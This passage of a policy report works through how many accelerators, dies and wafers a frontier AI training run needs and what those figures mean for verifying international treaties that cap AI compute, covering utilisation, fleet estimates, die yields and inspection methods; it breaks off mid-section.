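# How many wafers it takes to build a frontier AI training cluster, and what that means for treaties that limit compute

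## What is being converted into what, and why would a treaty need the answer?

Training an artificial intelligence model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and specialised chips called AI accelerators do nearly all of them. Engineers count the operations in FLOP (floating-point operations) and rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Factories called fabs make the processors inside accelerators, many at a time, on silicon discs called wafers. Several proposed international agreements would cap the computing power used for AI. To judge whether secret chip-making could defeat such a cap, one has to know how many wafers, and how many months of a fab's work, it takes to make the chips for one large training run.

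The logic chips for one frontier training run take thousands of wafers from a leading-edge fab, and a large modern fab starts roughly 20,000 wafers a month (a round figure, not a measurement of a particular fab). A reference run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, finished in 100 days on chips that turn 40% of their peak speed into useful work, needs about 146,000 H100s, Nvidia's most advanced accelerator in 2024. The main die in an H100 covers 814 mm², according to the chip industry publication SemiAnalysis, and a standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Even a wafer with no wasted edge and no defects could hold only 86 such dies, so the run needs at least 1,700 wafers. Real wafers lose some area at the edge and some dies to defects, so the true count is higher, by an amount that depends mostly on how many dies work.

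### From wafer to server

Chip-making starts with a design. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the design time for a leading accelerator at a year or longer. Designers tailor the chip to one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named for a nominal size, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means denser transistors, so the same area of silicon can do more arithmetic. The fab supplies the design data for its own process, so a finished design cannot easily be moved to a different fab.

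The fab then prints the design onto the wafer by lithography. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned plate called a photomask, wash away part of the coating and etch the material underneath. Other machines implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. The fab repeats this process, first to build the transistors and then to add the metal wiring between them, for hundreds of steps in all. Because the fab processes each wafer as a whole, its output is naturally measured in wafers. Wafer starts per month (wspm) is the number of new wafers a fab starts processing each month, and cycle time is how long one wafer takes from start to finish.

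A finished wafer carries a grid of rectangular chips, or dies. Contamination or an equipment fault can ruin any of them, and the die yield is the share that works well enough to use. The fab typically sends its wafers to another plant, where machines cut them up, test the dies and package the good ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, packages the H100 by joining its logic die, which does the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This method is called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). The package has room for six stacks, but according to SemiAnalysis, the standard server version has five 16 GB stacks and a dummy in the sixth place. Some packages fail in assembly, and the packaging yield is the share that survives. After a last round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, manufacturers build the accelerators into servers,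 which go into racks in a data centre.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12% of advanced logic die production in 2025, but over 90% of CoWoS advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply. Some of the processes used to make these chips are also used to make smartphone chips. An inspector counting wafers at a leading-edge fab would therefore be looking for a fairly small number of AI wafers among many more made for other products.

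### Why proposed agreements count chips

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It sets out a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of FLOP (10^24 in the draft). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained, so they use the amount of computation as an available proxy.

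Computing hardware is also the input that inspectors have the best chance of controlling. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI development draws on data, algorithms and computing hardware, and only the hardware is a physical asset. Accelerators are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. So a limit written in FLOP becomes, in practice, a limit on who holds how many chips and what they run on them. The draft from Scher and colleagues requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility.

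Inspectors could look for data centres instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both but expect chips to be the more reliable target, partly because covert data centres may be hard to detect and partly because advances in distributed training will let many sites work as one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They note that this threshold rests on a single open analysis. The reference cluster would draw about 146 MW, which is hard to hide at one site. If it were split evenly among fifteen sites, each would draw just under 10 MW, and satellites might miss them.

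All of this depends on a complete count of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Cameras, inspectors and power meters at a declared data centre help only with the first job and part of the second, and they give no information about a chip that never entered the register. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement starts. If a fab keeps making unrecorded chips, inspectors have to keep searching, and the search gets harder as the hidden stock grows.

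Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Baker (2023) reviewed the agency's record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found no case in which a state had diverted a significant quantity of material from a facility under standard IAEA safeguards. But the early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. The cases are few, but they all point to activity that an inventory of declared sites leaves out.

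Existing chips can go missing as well as new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips, out of 20.2 million, have no traceable owner. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would fill the reference cluster almost seven times over. A treaty has to deal with that stock separately, because even perfect accounting at the fabs would not find it.

### How inspectors would watch production

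Article VI of the draft from Scher and colleagues covers chip-making. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of each new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared cluster. Monitoring would cover logic and HBM fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. If nobody can track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until somebody can.

The trade rules are stricter for chip-making equipment than for AI chips. Chip sales among member states would carry a presumption of approval, while equipment sales would need the consensus of the governing council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by noting that an AI chip is useful for a few years while a fab can keep producing for many, and that a state might join, build up a supply chain and then leave. The council could also cap total annual chip production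 to prevent stockpiling. If monitoring proved infeasible, they propose banning all new AI chips.

They think monitoring is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading nodes depend on. They allow for one exception, China's domestic industry. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, has run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips on processes of roughly 7 nm and 6 nm. If the reference cluster takes thousands of wafers at a leading-edge node, a supply chain outside TSMC has already produced wafers on a comparable scale, though each carries less computing power.

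The draft leaves the definition of a production facility and the methods of monitoring to annexes that have yet to be written. Those annexes would need a figure for how large a discrepancy matters. Baker's 2023 report helps here because it distinguishes three ways a state could make undeclared chips.

- A declared fab could **under-report its output**. Inspectors could put instruments on the machines, compare purchases of materials with declared production, and watch what leaves the gate.
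- A declared fab could contain **undeclared machines**. Inspectors could search for them and check the building against its plans for hidden rooms.
- A state could run an **undeclared fab**. Other states would have to rely on satellites and intelligence, on the sales records of equipment makers, and on short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

A few thousand wafers is a small quantity for a declared fab. At 20,000 wafer starts a month, 2,400 wafers is 1% of a year's starts. Inspectors would have to account for wafers to within about 1%, at a plant that routinely scraps some of them. They would also have to decide what counts as one plant. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs that operate as one because an automated overhead track carries wafers between them, though US export controls treat them as separate sites.

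Serial numbers would help with part of this. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya explains that an industry-standard chip identifier typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, and that the fab burns it into the silicon during wafer testing. If TSMC published a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, nobody could later delete chips from them undetected. The fingerprint would do much less to expose a fab that never recorded some of its chips. Nacicankaya considers that scenario contrived for chips already made, but a treaty that capped production would give states a reason to attempt it.

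For an undeclared fab, by contrast, producing a few thousand wafers is a great deal of work. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Scher and colleagues call the development of chip production "lengthy and conspicuous". These judgements are reasonable, but neither work bases them on an estimate of how big the hidden plant would have to be. Wafer arithmetic can supply that estimate, but even a small number of wafers would not show that any state could obtain the lithography machines, get a process to work, or hide the building.

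### The chain from FLOP to months

The conversion has four links, and each is a division by some quantity that outsiders know only roughly.

| Link | Divide by | Reference run | Main uncertain input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP to accelerators | useful operations per chip over the whole run | about 146,000 H100s | utilisation, the share of peak speed that does useful work |
| Accelerators to good dies | packaging yield | 146,000, plus replacements for failed packages | packaging yield |
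| Good dies to wafers | working dies per wafer | at least 1,700 wafers | die yield |
| Wafers to months | wafer starts per month | a fraction of one month's starts at 20,000 | the share of the fab's starts that the chips can claim |

The second link is simple for the H100 because each package has one logic die; an accelerator with two would double the die count. For the last link, dividing the number of wafers by monthly wafer starts gives the time a fab needs to start them all. Cycle time, which is how long a wafer takes to go through the fab, must be added to that. Because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, a batch that a large fab could start within days will take far longer to finish.

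The links in the conversion are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If utilisation is half of what an analyst assumed, the run needs twice as many wafers, and if die yield is also half, it needs four times as many. A secret producer would probably do worse than TSMC on yield and on speed per chip, so wafer counts based on a leading-edge fab are closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

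Inspectors would more often use the chain backwards, from wafers to computing power. If a fab cannot account for 500 wafers, for example, those wafers could supply at most 43,000 H100s, assuming an unachievable upper limit of 86 good dies per wafer. That is less than a third of the reference cluster, but those chips could still complete the reference run if they ran for about 340 days.

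## How many accelerators does a frontier training run take?

To get the number of accelerators, divide the arithmetic in the whole run by the useful arithmetic that one chip can do before the run ends:

N = C / (P × U × T)

C is the run's total FLOP, P is one chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, U is utilisation and T is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic ("dense" means that the rating excludes any speedup from skipping multiplications by zero). At 40% utilisation, it does 3.96 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.42 × 10^21 over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The reference run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 146,000 H100s.

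Nvidia publishes P and the operator chooses T, but outsiders have to estimate U and C. Each row of the table differs from the reference run only in the way stated.

| Change to the reference run | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 146,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation still 40% | 73,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation 35% | 84,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 195,000 |
| 200 days | 73,000 |
| Ten times the compute (5 × 10^27 FLOP) | 1,460,000 |

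Eight-bit arithmetic represents each number with half as many bits as 16-bit arithmetic, which makes it less accurate but lets an H100 do about twice as many operations a second. The table has two 8-bit rows because developers tend to achieve a smaller share of this higher peak speed. The effects of combined changes multiply, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation over 200 days needs 42,000 H100s, less than a third of the reference cluster.

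Duration is the easiest input for a secret developer to change. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that if a run would take longer than about nine months, the developer would do better to start later, with better chips and methods. A nine-month reference run would need about 54,000 H100s. The nine-month limit depends on hardware and algorithms continuing to improve at their historic rates. If a treaty slowed both, a secret developer would lose less by training for longer, and could finish the reference run in two years with 20,000 H100s.

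### Is 40% utilisation realistic?

Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from other chips, repeating calculations and recovering from breakdowns. The SemiAnalysis report *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the best utilisation on H100s at about 40% in 16-bit arithmetic and 35% in 8-bit, for models with around a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers).

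Breakdowns matter more as a cluster grows. Each H100 has its own network link, and if a link lasts five years on average, Patel and Nishball calculate that a cluster of 100,000 will see its first link failure in about 26 minutes. On the same assumption, the reference cluster would see its first in 18 minutes. If the 100,000-chip cluster saves its progress every 100 steps, at two seconds a step, one failure can lose up to 229 chip-days of work. A newer method, in which a spare server copies the model from the memory of working chips, cuts the loss to about four chip-days. Patel and Nishball report that most leading labs use it and many smaller firms do not. A secret developer with little experience of large clusters could easily end up at 30% or below. It would also need spare servers, which N does not include.

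The formula agrees with their report's estimate that 100,000 H100s running for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic would do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster's combined 8-bit peak is 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and multiplying by 35% utilization and 8.64 million seconds gives 5.99 × 10^26 FLOP. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, the same cluster would do 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the reference run needs a cluster 1.46 times as large.

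They also describe an older run, in which OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on about 20,000 A100s (the H100's predecessor) over 90 to 100 days, which implies a utilisation of 40–44%. So a good team achieves about 40%, which is a reasonable default for a leading developer.

The previous section's power estimate for the reference cluster needs adjusting from 146 MW to roughly 220 MW. The lower figure follows from Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of 1 kW per chip. Patel and Nishball put the power needed by 100,000 H100s, with their servers and networking, at about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. The higher power draw would make the cluster harder to hide.

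### How large are frontier runs?

Total FLOP is the hardest input to estimate because most developers do not publish it. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's database, the main public one, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This report uses that estimate for its reference run.

An estimate's quality depends on what the developer has revealed. If the sizes of the model and its training data are public, the usual rule is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has the same figure and grades it "high-precision". It gives the same grade to its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, which it worked out from xAI's hardware, the training time and public statements. The Grok 3 method is the accelerator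 formula in reverse, multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and training time to get the FLOP.

Estimates based on cost are less precise. In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP to dollars by dividing by the useful FLOP a chip does in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rental price, which they assume is $1.50 to $3.00. At those prices, the reference run's 351 million chip-hours would cost between $530 million and $1.05 billion. The same method can convert dollars to FLOP, but developers tend to be vague about costs. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI could estimate only that the run took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

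When a developer reveals even less, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to training compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate compute for the others. Epoch AI tested the method by holding back known models one at a time and estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

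Errors of that size change the chip count by the same factor. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and graded the estimate "low-precision". A comment on the LessWrong post *how to update if pre training is dead* calculates that the model took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation. A 100-day run would take 19,000 H100s at the lower figure and 88,000 at the higher one.

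Even less is public about the models of late 2026. In 2025, OpenAI and Google had already released too little for Epoch AI to estimate the training compute of o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but loss cannot be converted into a chip count. No public FLOP figure has come to light for GPT-6.2 Astra or for Google's current Gemini models.

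Anthropic has revealed more, and its figures suggest smaller runs. In early December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the disclosure, reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, thinks training methods are improving so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic clarified that its figure also covers the later stages of training.

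A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s, a fifth of the reference cluster, running for 100 days. California's and New York's frontier AI laws use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25. Negotiators of a compute treaty would face the same problem as those legislators, since a limit based on the largest known run would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

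McCandlish said "most," so some runs could have been larger. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who publishes detailed compute estimates, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models having used more compute. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. On the reference assumptions, those runs would take 88,000 and 439,000 H100s.

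These guesses are very uncertain. Nesov's earlier post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gave 1.3 × 10^27 as the probable figure for another of Anthropic's largest models, Mythos 5. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov also halved an estimate of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

No documented run is larger than Grok 4's, so 5 × 10^26 FLOP remains the base case. That is high for a typical 2026 release, at least from Anthropic, and may be low for the largest runs now being planned.

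### Reinforcement learning needs more chips per FLOP

Developers first pretrain a model by teaching it to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which has the model attempt tasks and rewards good attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

RL accounts for a growing part of recent progress. 机器之心 compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), yet their scores rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. OpenAI has also shifted compute toward RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale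 up the later stages of training on a smaller model.

This affects the chip count because RL uses chips inefficiently. The model must write long attempts before they can be graded, and generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for RL in the body of their article and 1–10% in the appendix.

If half of the reference run's FLOP went to RL at 10% utilisation and the other half to pretraining at 40%, the run would need about 366,000 H100s for 100 days, two and a half times the reference cluster. The even split is only an illustration, although some outside analysts think xAI used nearly as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining. The reference cluster of 146,000 H100s is therefore more likely to be too small than too large for a run with a lot of RL.

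### A second target, for a whole research programme

A developer also needs chips before the final run, to test ideas in small experiments, generate synthetic training data, and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of released models.

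For comparison, Denain and Wu then looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu took each company's spending over a year, matched it to the models released in a window one quarter later, estimated the FLOP in those models' final runs and converted the FLOP to dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, prices and uncertain FLOP counts. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound.

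They caution that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP, because chips are less busy during experiments than during final runs. Shares of spending are more useful for counting chips, though. Renters pay for chip-hours whether or not the chips are busy, so a share of spending is close to a share of chip-hours.

That lets us derive a target for a whole programme, assuming the developer does one final run of reference size a year. The reference run takes 14.6 million chip-days, or 40,000 H100s for a full year. If that is 9.6% of the year's total, the programme needs about 420,000 H100s. With Z.ai's share it needs 326,000, and with MiniMax's 177,000. Each of these fleets is big enough to set aside 146,000 chips for 100 days. We set the **programme target** at about 420,000 H100s for one year, nearly three times the reference cluster.

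The leading developers' fleets offer a way to test this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them were using in December 2025 for research and serving customers combined. The estimates draw on disclosed power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and Epoch AI's own study of data centres.

| Developer | H100e, median | 90% interval | Reference clusters |
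|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10.8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 8.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.8 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4.2 |

OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, which puts the R&D half at about 450,000, close to the programme target. Some of that agreement must be luck, since outsiders do not know how large OpenAI's final runs were in 2025. But the agreement suggests that 420,000 is the right order of magnitude for a leading developer in that year. Half of OpenAI's fleet was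 about 870,000 H100e by December 2025, and spending has risen steeply since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Based on Anthropic's own numbers, a final training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100 days on about 2.5% of the chips the company had at the end of 2025. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

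A secret programme might not need all of this, because a developer that already knows what works can skip many of the experiments. It might learn from published papers, stolen documents or the outputs of another company's model. MiniMax fits that pattern. Its share of spending on final runs is the highest of the three companies, and Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai also trails the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

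Both numbers are useful for a treaty. A state would need the reference cluster of 146,000 accelerators to carry out a known recipe, and something closer to the programme target of 420,000 to develop its own. Even the larger figure excludes chips for running the finished model, and running models took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

Both targets are small compared with the computing power that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100e, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The reference cluster is less than 1% of either figure, and the programme target is 2–3%. The Anthropic and Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known, exceeded both targets on its own, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation it could finish the reference run in three weeks.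 *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) describes an earlier record holder. Twenty such runs a month is about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, most of a reference run.

### What H100-equivalents hide

Fleet estimates like these count different kinds of chip in H100 equivalents, based on each chip's peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI warns that actual performance may differ.

Precision is one reason. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and so are most older chips. Nvidia's new Rubin generation is 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov's comment on backslashN's post. A Rubin chip therefore counts as 2.2 times as many H100s in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If a treaty limits H100-equivalents without specifying the precision, a state could choose whichever makes its stock look smaller. FLOP totals have the same weakness, since a run of 3 × 10^26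 FLOP needs roughly half as many chips in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

The measure leaves out memory. During training, a model of GPT-4's size (1.8 trillion parameters, according to Patel and Nishball) takes up as much as 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it takes at least 135 of them to hold one copy. The memory within each group of tightly linked chips also matters, because data moves much faster inside a group than between groups. A standard server links eight H100s, which have 0.64 terabytes in total. The comment on *how to update if pre training is dead* gives 1.5 terabytes for eight of Nvidia's later B200s and 13.7 terabytes for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, enough to run a model of 7 trillion parameters in one rack. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that this capacity decides which companies can serve the largest models efficiently. It also affects training, because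 models now generate so much text during RL.

The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, is the clearest example of the interconnect problem. It has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but the links between chips are slower. Partly because of this, Denain and Wu assume a pretraining utilisation of only 15–35%. At that utilisation, the reference run would need between 167,000 and 390,000 H800s. H100-equivalents are an even rougher measure for Huawei's accelerators, which differ from Nvidia's in more than their links.

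The layout of a cluster can have a similar effect. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta cluster of up to 32,000 chips in eight groups, where links between groups are seven times slower than links within them. Engineers give each group its own copy of the model, so the groups exchange only updates. A state that split the reference cluster among many small sites would depend even more on this technique, and slow connections would probably still reduce utilisation to some extent.

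Epoch AI has begun to measure the difference for inference, or running finished models. Its Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Using the index, Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A register kept in H100-equivalents would have left out much of that growth.

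Two chips with the same rating can also use very different areas of silicon, so the figures of 146,000 and 420,000 convert directly to wafers only if they refer to physical H100s.

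## How many working accelerators does one wafer give?

A wafer from a leading-edge fab gives roughly 30 to 45 working H100s, so the reference cluster of 146,000 takes about 3,100 to 5,000 wafers. That is two to three times the theoretical minimum of 1,700. The range is wide because chipmakers rarely publish their die yields.

### Fitting rectangles on a round wafer

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer, before any losses to defects, is

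gross dies = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the usable part of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term is the usable area divided by the die area. The second subtracts an estimate of the number of dies that the round edge cuts through, which is the circumference of the usable part divided by the diagonal of a square die. Epoch AI assumes the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, so d is 294 mm. For the H100's 814 mm² die, the formula gives 83.4 − 22.9, or about 60 gross dies.

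A direct count gives a slightly higher number. A lithography machine exposes only a small field at a time, which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put at 26 × 33 mm in a March 2026 podcast interview. The H100's 814 mm² die therefore cannot be square and must be at least 31.3 mm long. If dies of 26 × 31.3 mm are laid out in a regular grid centred on the wafer, 67 fit inside the 294 mm circle. Real wafers lose a few positions to test patterns and identification marks, so 60 is a sensible working figure, but it could overstate the number of wafers needed by up to a tenth.

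Small dies waste much less of the wafer's area at the edge. Roughly 610 dies of 100 mm², about the size of a smartphone processor, fit on the same wafer, and they waste about 10% of its area at the edge, compared with 27% for the H100.

The exposure field is also why Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has two dies per chip. One exposure can print at most 858 mm², and the H100 already fills most of that. Epoch AI describes Blackwell's B200 as two dies of about 800 mm² each in one package. The join slows signals, which take about 300 clock cycles to cross from one die to the other, according to Longport's *SemiAnalysis Massive Teardown*.

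A wafer holds 61 gross dies at 800 mm² per die. Each B200 needs two dies, so that is enough for 30. If 60% of the dies work, the wafer yields 18 pairs. Epoch AI estimates the B200's packaging yield at 65% to 95%, which leaves 12 to 17 finished chips. An H100 wafer with the same die yield gives about 35 H100s.

Each B200 does about twice as much arithmetic as an H100, which roughly makes up for getting fewer of them from a wafer. Patel put Blackwell's 16-bit speed loosely at 1 or 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At the upper figure, the reference run takes about 72,000 B200s, which need 4,200 to 6,100 wafers depending on packaging yield. The same run on H100s, again at 60% die yield, takes 4,200 wafers. The two chips come from the same family of TSMC processes, so a wafer of either carries a similar amount of computing power. A treaty body that counted packages would count half as many B200s as H100s from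 the same number of wafers.

### Why defects hit large dies hardest

Fabs measure cleanliness by defect density, the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.1. A wafer has 679 cm² of usable area, so it would have about 68 defects. A wafer can hold 610 dies of 100 mm² each, and the defects would spoil at most 68 of them, so most could be sold. An H100 wafer has only 60 dies, each more than eight times as large, so the average die would have 0.8 defects.

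An average of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the dies fail, since some dies catch two or three defects and others none. If defects fall independently and evenly, the share of dies with none follows the Poisson formula:

Y = e^(−AD)

A is the die area in square centimetres and D is the defect density. For the H100, AD is 8.14 × 0.1 = 0.814 and the yield is 44%.

In practice defects cluster. A scratch or a burst of particles may put ten flaws in one small patch, and a die with ten flaws is no more useless than a die with one. For the same total number of defects, clustering leaves more dies clean, so the Poisson formula tends to be too pessimistic for large dies. Murphy's model corrects for this by assuming that defect density varies from place to place, and averaging over the variation:

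Y = [(1 − e^(−AD)) / AD]²

The negative binomial model has an adjustable clustering parameter, α:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A small α means heavy clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches Poisson. The table uses α = 2.

| Defects per cm² | 100 mm² die, Poisson | H100 die, Poisson | H100 die, Murphy | H100 die, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 47% | 51% |
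| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 6% | 11% |

When defect density rises from 0.05 to 0.2 per cm², the small die's yield falls by 13 percentage points, while the H100 loses more than two-thirds of its output in the Poisson model. A fab could therefore make phone chips profitably and still be nearly useless for H100-sized dies, so an inspector could learn little about its capacity for large chips from its record on small ones.

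The choice of yield model hardly matters unless the defect density is high. At 0.5 defects per cm², the negative binomial model predicts six times as many good dies as the Poisson model. This adds uncertainty to estimates for a new or struggling fab, even if its defect density is known.

Designers prefer two dies to one giant one partly because of the limit on exposure size, but also because smaller dies are more likely to work. In the Poisson model at 0.1 defects per cm², 20% of 1,600 mm² dies would work, compared with 45% of 800 mm² dies. Because the manufacturer can test the smaller dies before joining them, it can pair good ones and throw away only the bad ones.

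### Rescuing faulty dies

The formulas above assume that any defect ruins the die, but an accelerator consists largely of identical cores, and a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. The full H100 design has 144 cores, of which Nvidia enables 132 in the server version, so a die with up to twelve faulty cores can still be sold as an H100.

Graphics cards also ship with parts of the die disabled. TechPowerUp reports that the die in Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 128 MB of cache, a small fast memory, of which the card uses 96 MB. The number of disabled parts isn't a reliable count of defects, because companies also switch off working parts to make every unit meet the same specification or to create a cheaper product.

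Spare parts can raise the yield a lot. Suppose half of the H100's area belongs to cores and other parts with spares. Hardly any die has enough defects to use up twelve spare cores, so a die fails only if a defect lands in the other half. At 0.1 defects per cm², the Poisson yield is then e^(−0.407), or 67%, instead of 44%. If three-quarters of the area is repairable, the yield rises to 82%. Both area shares are assumptions, and in practice some faults in a core will disable more than that core.

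A secret producer might be able to use even more of its defective dies. Nvidia needs every H100 to perform alike because customers pay for a specification. A state making chips for its own use could keep a die with 100 working cores and accept three-quarters of the speed. It would need to group dies of similar speed, because in most large training runs the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Even so, a state could probably tolerate a higher defect density in large dies than a company could.

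### From good dies to wafers

Epoch AI combines these quantities in a short formula:

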